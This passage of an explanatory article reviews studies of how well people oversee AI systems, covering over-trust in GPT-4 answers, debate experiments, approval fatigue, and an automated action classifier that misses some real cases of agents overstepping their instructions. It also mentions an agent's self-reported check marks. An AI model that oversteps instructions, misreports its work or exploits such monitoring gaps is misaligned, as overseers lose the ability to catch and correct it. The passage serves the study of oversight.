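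Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. They did better than the others on questions where the model was wrong, perhaps because they had to consider the alternative. But this benefit appeared only in an exploratory analysis, and the arguments didn't significantly improve accuracy overall.

The second study gave people more time and better evidence. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without chatbots. Half also received a list from GPT-4 of points to investigate.

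The lists didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answers were also right 73% of the time, but their scores varied much more. Two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. Most of those 106 scored close to GPT-4's own accuracy.

On average, the online research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. The same happened in a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have grown more confident in the conclusion each time they confirmed one of them.

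Some of this would be reasonable. Suppose a wrong answer contains ten claims, one of which is false, and a right answer contains none. A reviewer who thinks the answer is 75% likely to be right checks three claims at random. If all three are true, the reviewer should become slightly more confident, since

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.81

But 30% of the time, a reviewer of a wrong answer finds the false claim and rejects the answer. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 57% (0.7 × 0.81). It rose in the experiment, so people seem to have given too much weight to the details they confirmed. Misleading sources could also have raised their confidence, especially on questions hard enough for GPT-4 to get wrong.

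Recchia and colleagues also question an earlier, more hopeful finding by Bowman and colleagues that people working with a language model answered difficult questions better than either could alone. In the experiment's factual knowledge section, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, perhaps because they talked longer about harder questions. But it's also possible that the teams did well because people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy will stop working if AI systems come to know everything their reviewers know.

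In other experiments, people judged better after a debate than after hearing from a single AI advisor assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. An advisor that gives its own best answer is harder to improve on, because it is usually right. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges using any such method had done better than judges who just asked a leading model for its best answer.

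### Designing reviews that people can carry out

One remedy is to ask people for fewer approvals and make each request more likely to matter. The testers in Anthropic's experiment rejected dangerous commands less often as they received more requests. But even early in a session they approved about five out of six of the dangerous ones, so cutting the number of requests isn't enough on its own.

An automated filter could achieve this. In an earlier test on the ordinary work of Anthropic's employees, its classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and one is dangerous, such a filter would flag about four harmless ones and probably the dangerous one. A person who reviewed only those five would be right to be suspicious far more often, and could spend several minutes on each. Auto mode works slightly differently, since the agent usually looks for a safer route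 when the classifier blocks an action, and the user takes over after repeated blocks. Anthropic also found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, so it still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes.

Checks should also be independent of the system under review. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that it will "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of the agent's actions, the classifier did worse on the 52 cases. An independent check would have helped in the Microsoft study, where the check marks came from the agent's own record. Even without the explanations, the classifier isn't fully independent, because it is a version of Claude and may misjudge the same situations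 as the agent it reviews.

Reviewers might also evaluate an agent's work better if they had to say what would prove it wrong before approving it. Most of the programmers who missed a defect had checked something, but few had tested the requirement that the code violated. Prompting reviewers to name the most likely failure and test for it would address this directly, though Dissanayake and colleagues didn't try it.

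Whatever the oversight design, planting errors of varying difficulty is a better test of reviewers than their confidence or approval rates, which don't show whether they are effective. Varying the difficulty matters because the share of hidden defects that programmers fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A company that used only one of those tasks could conclude that its reviewers were nearly useless or fairly reliable, depending on the task.
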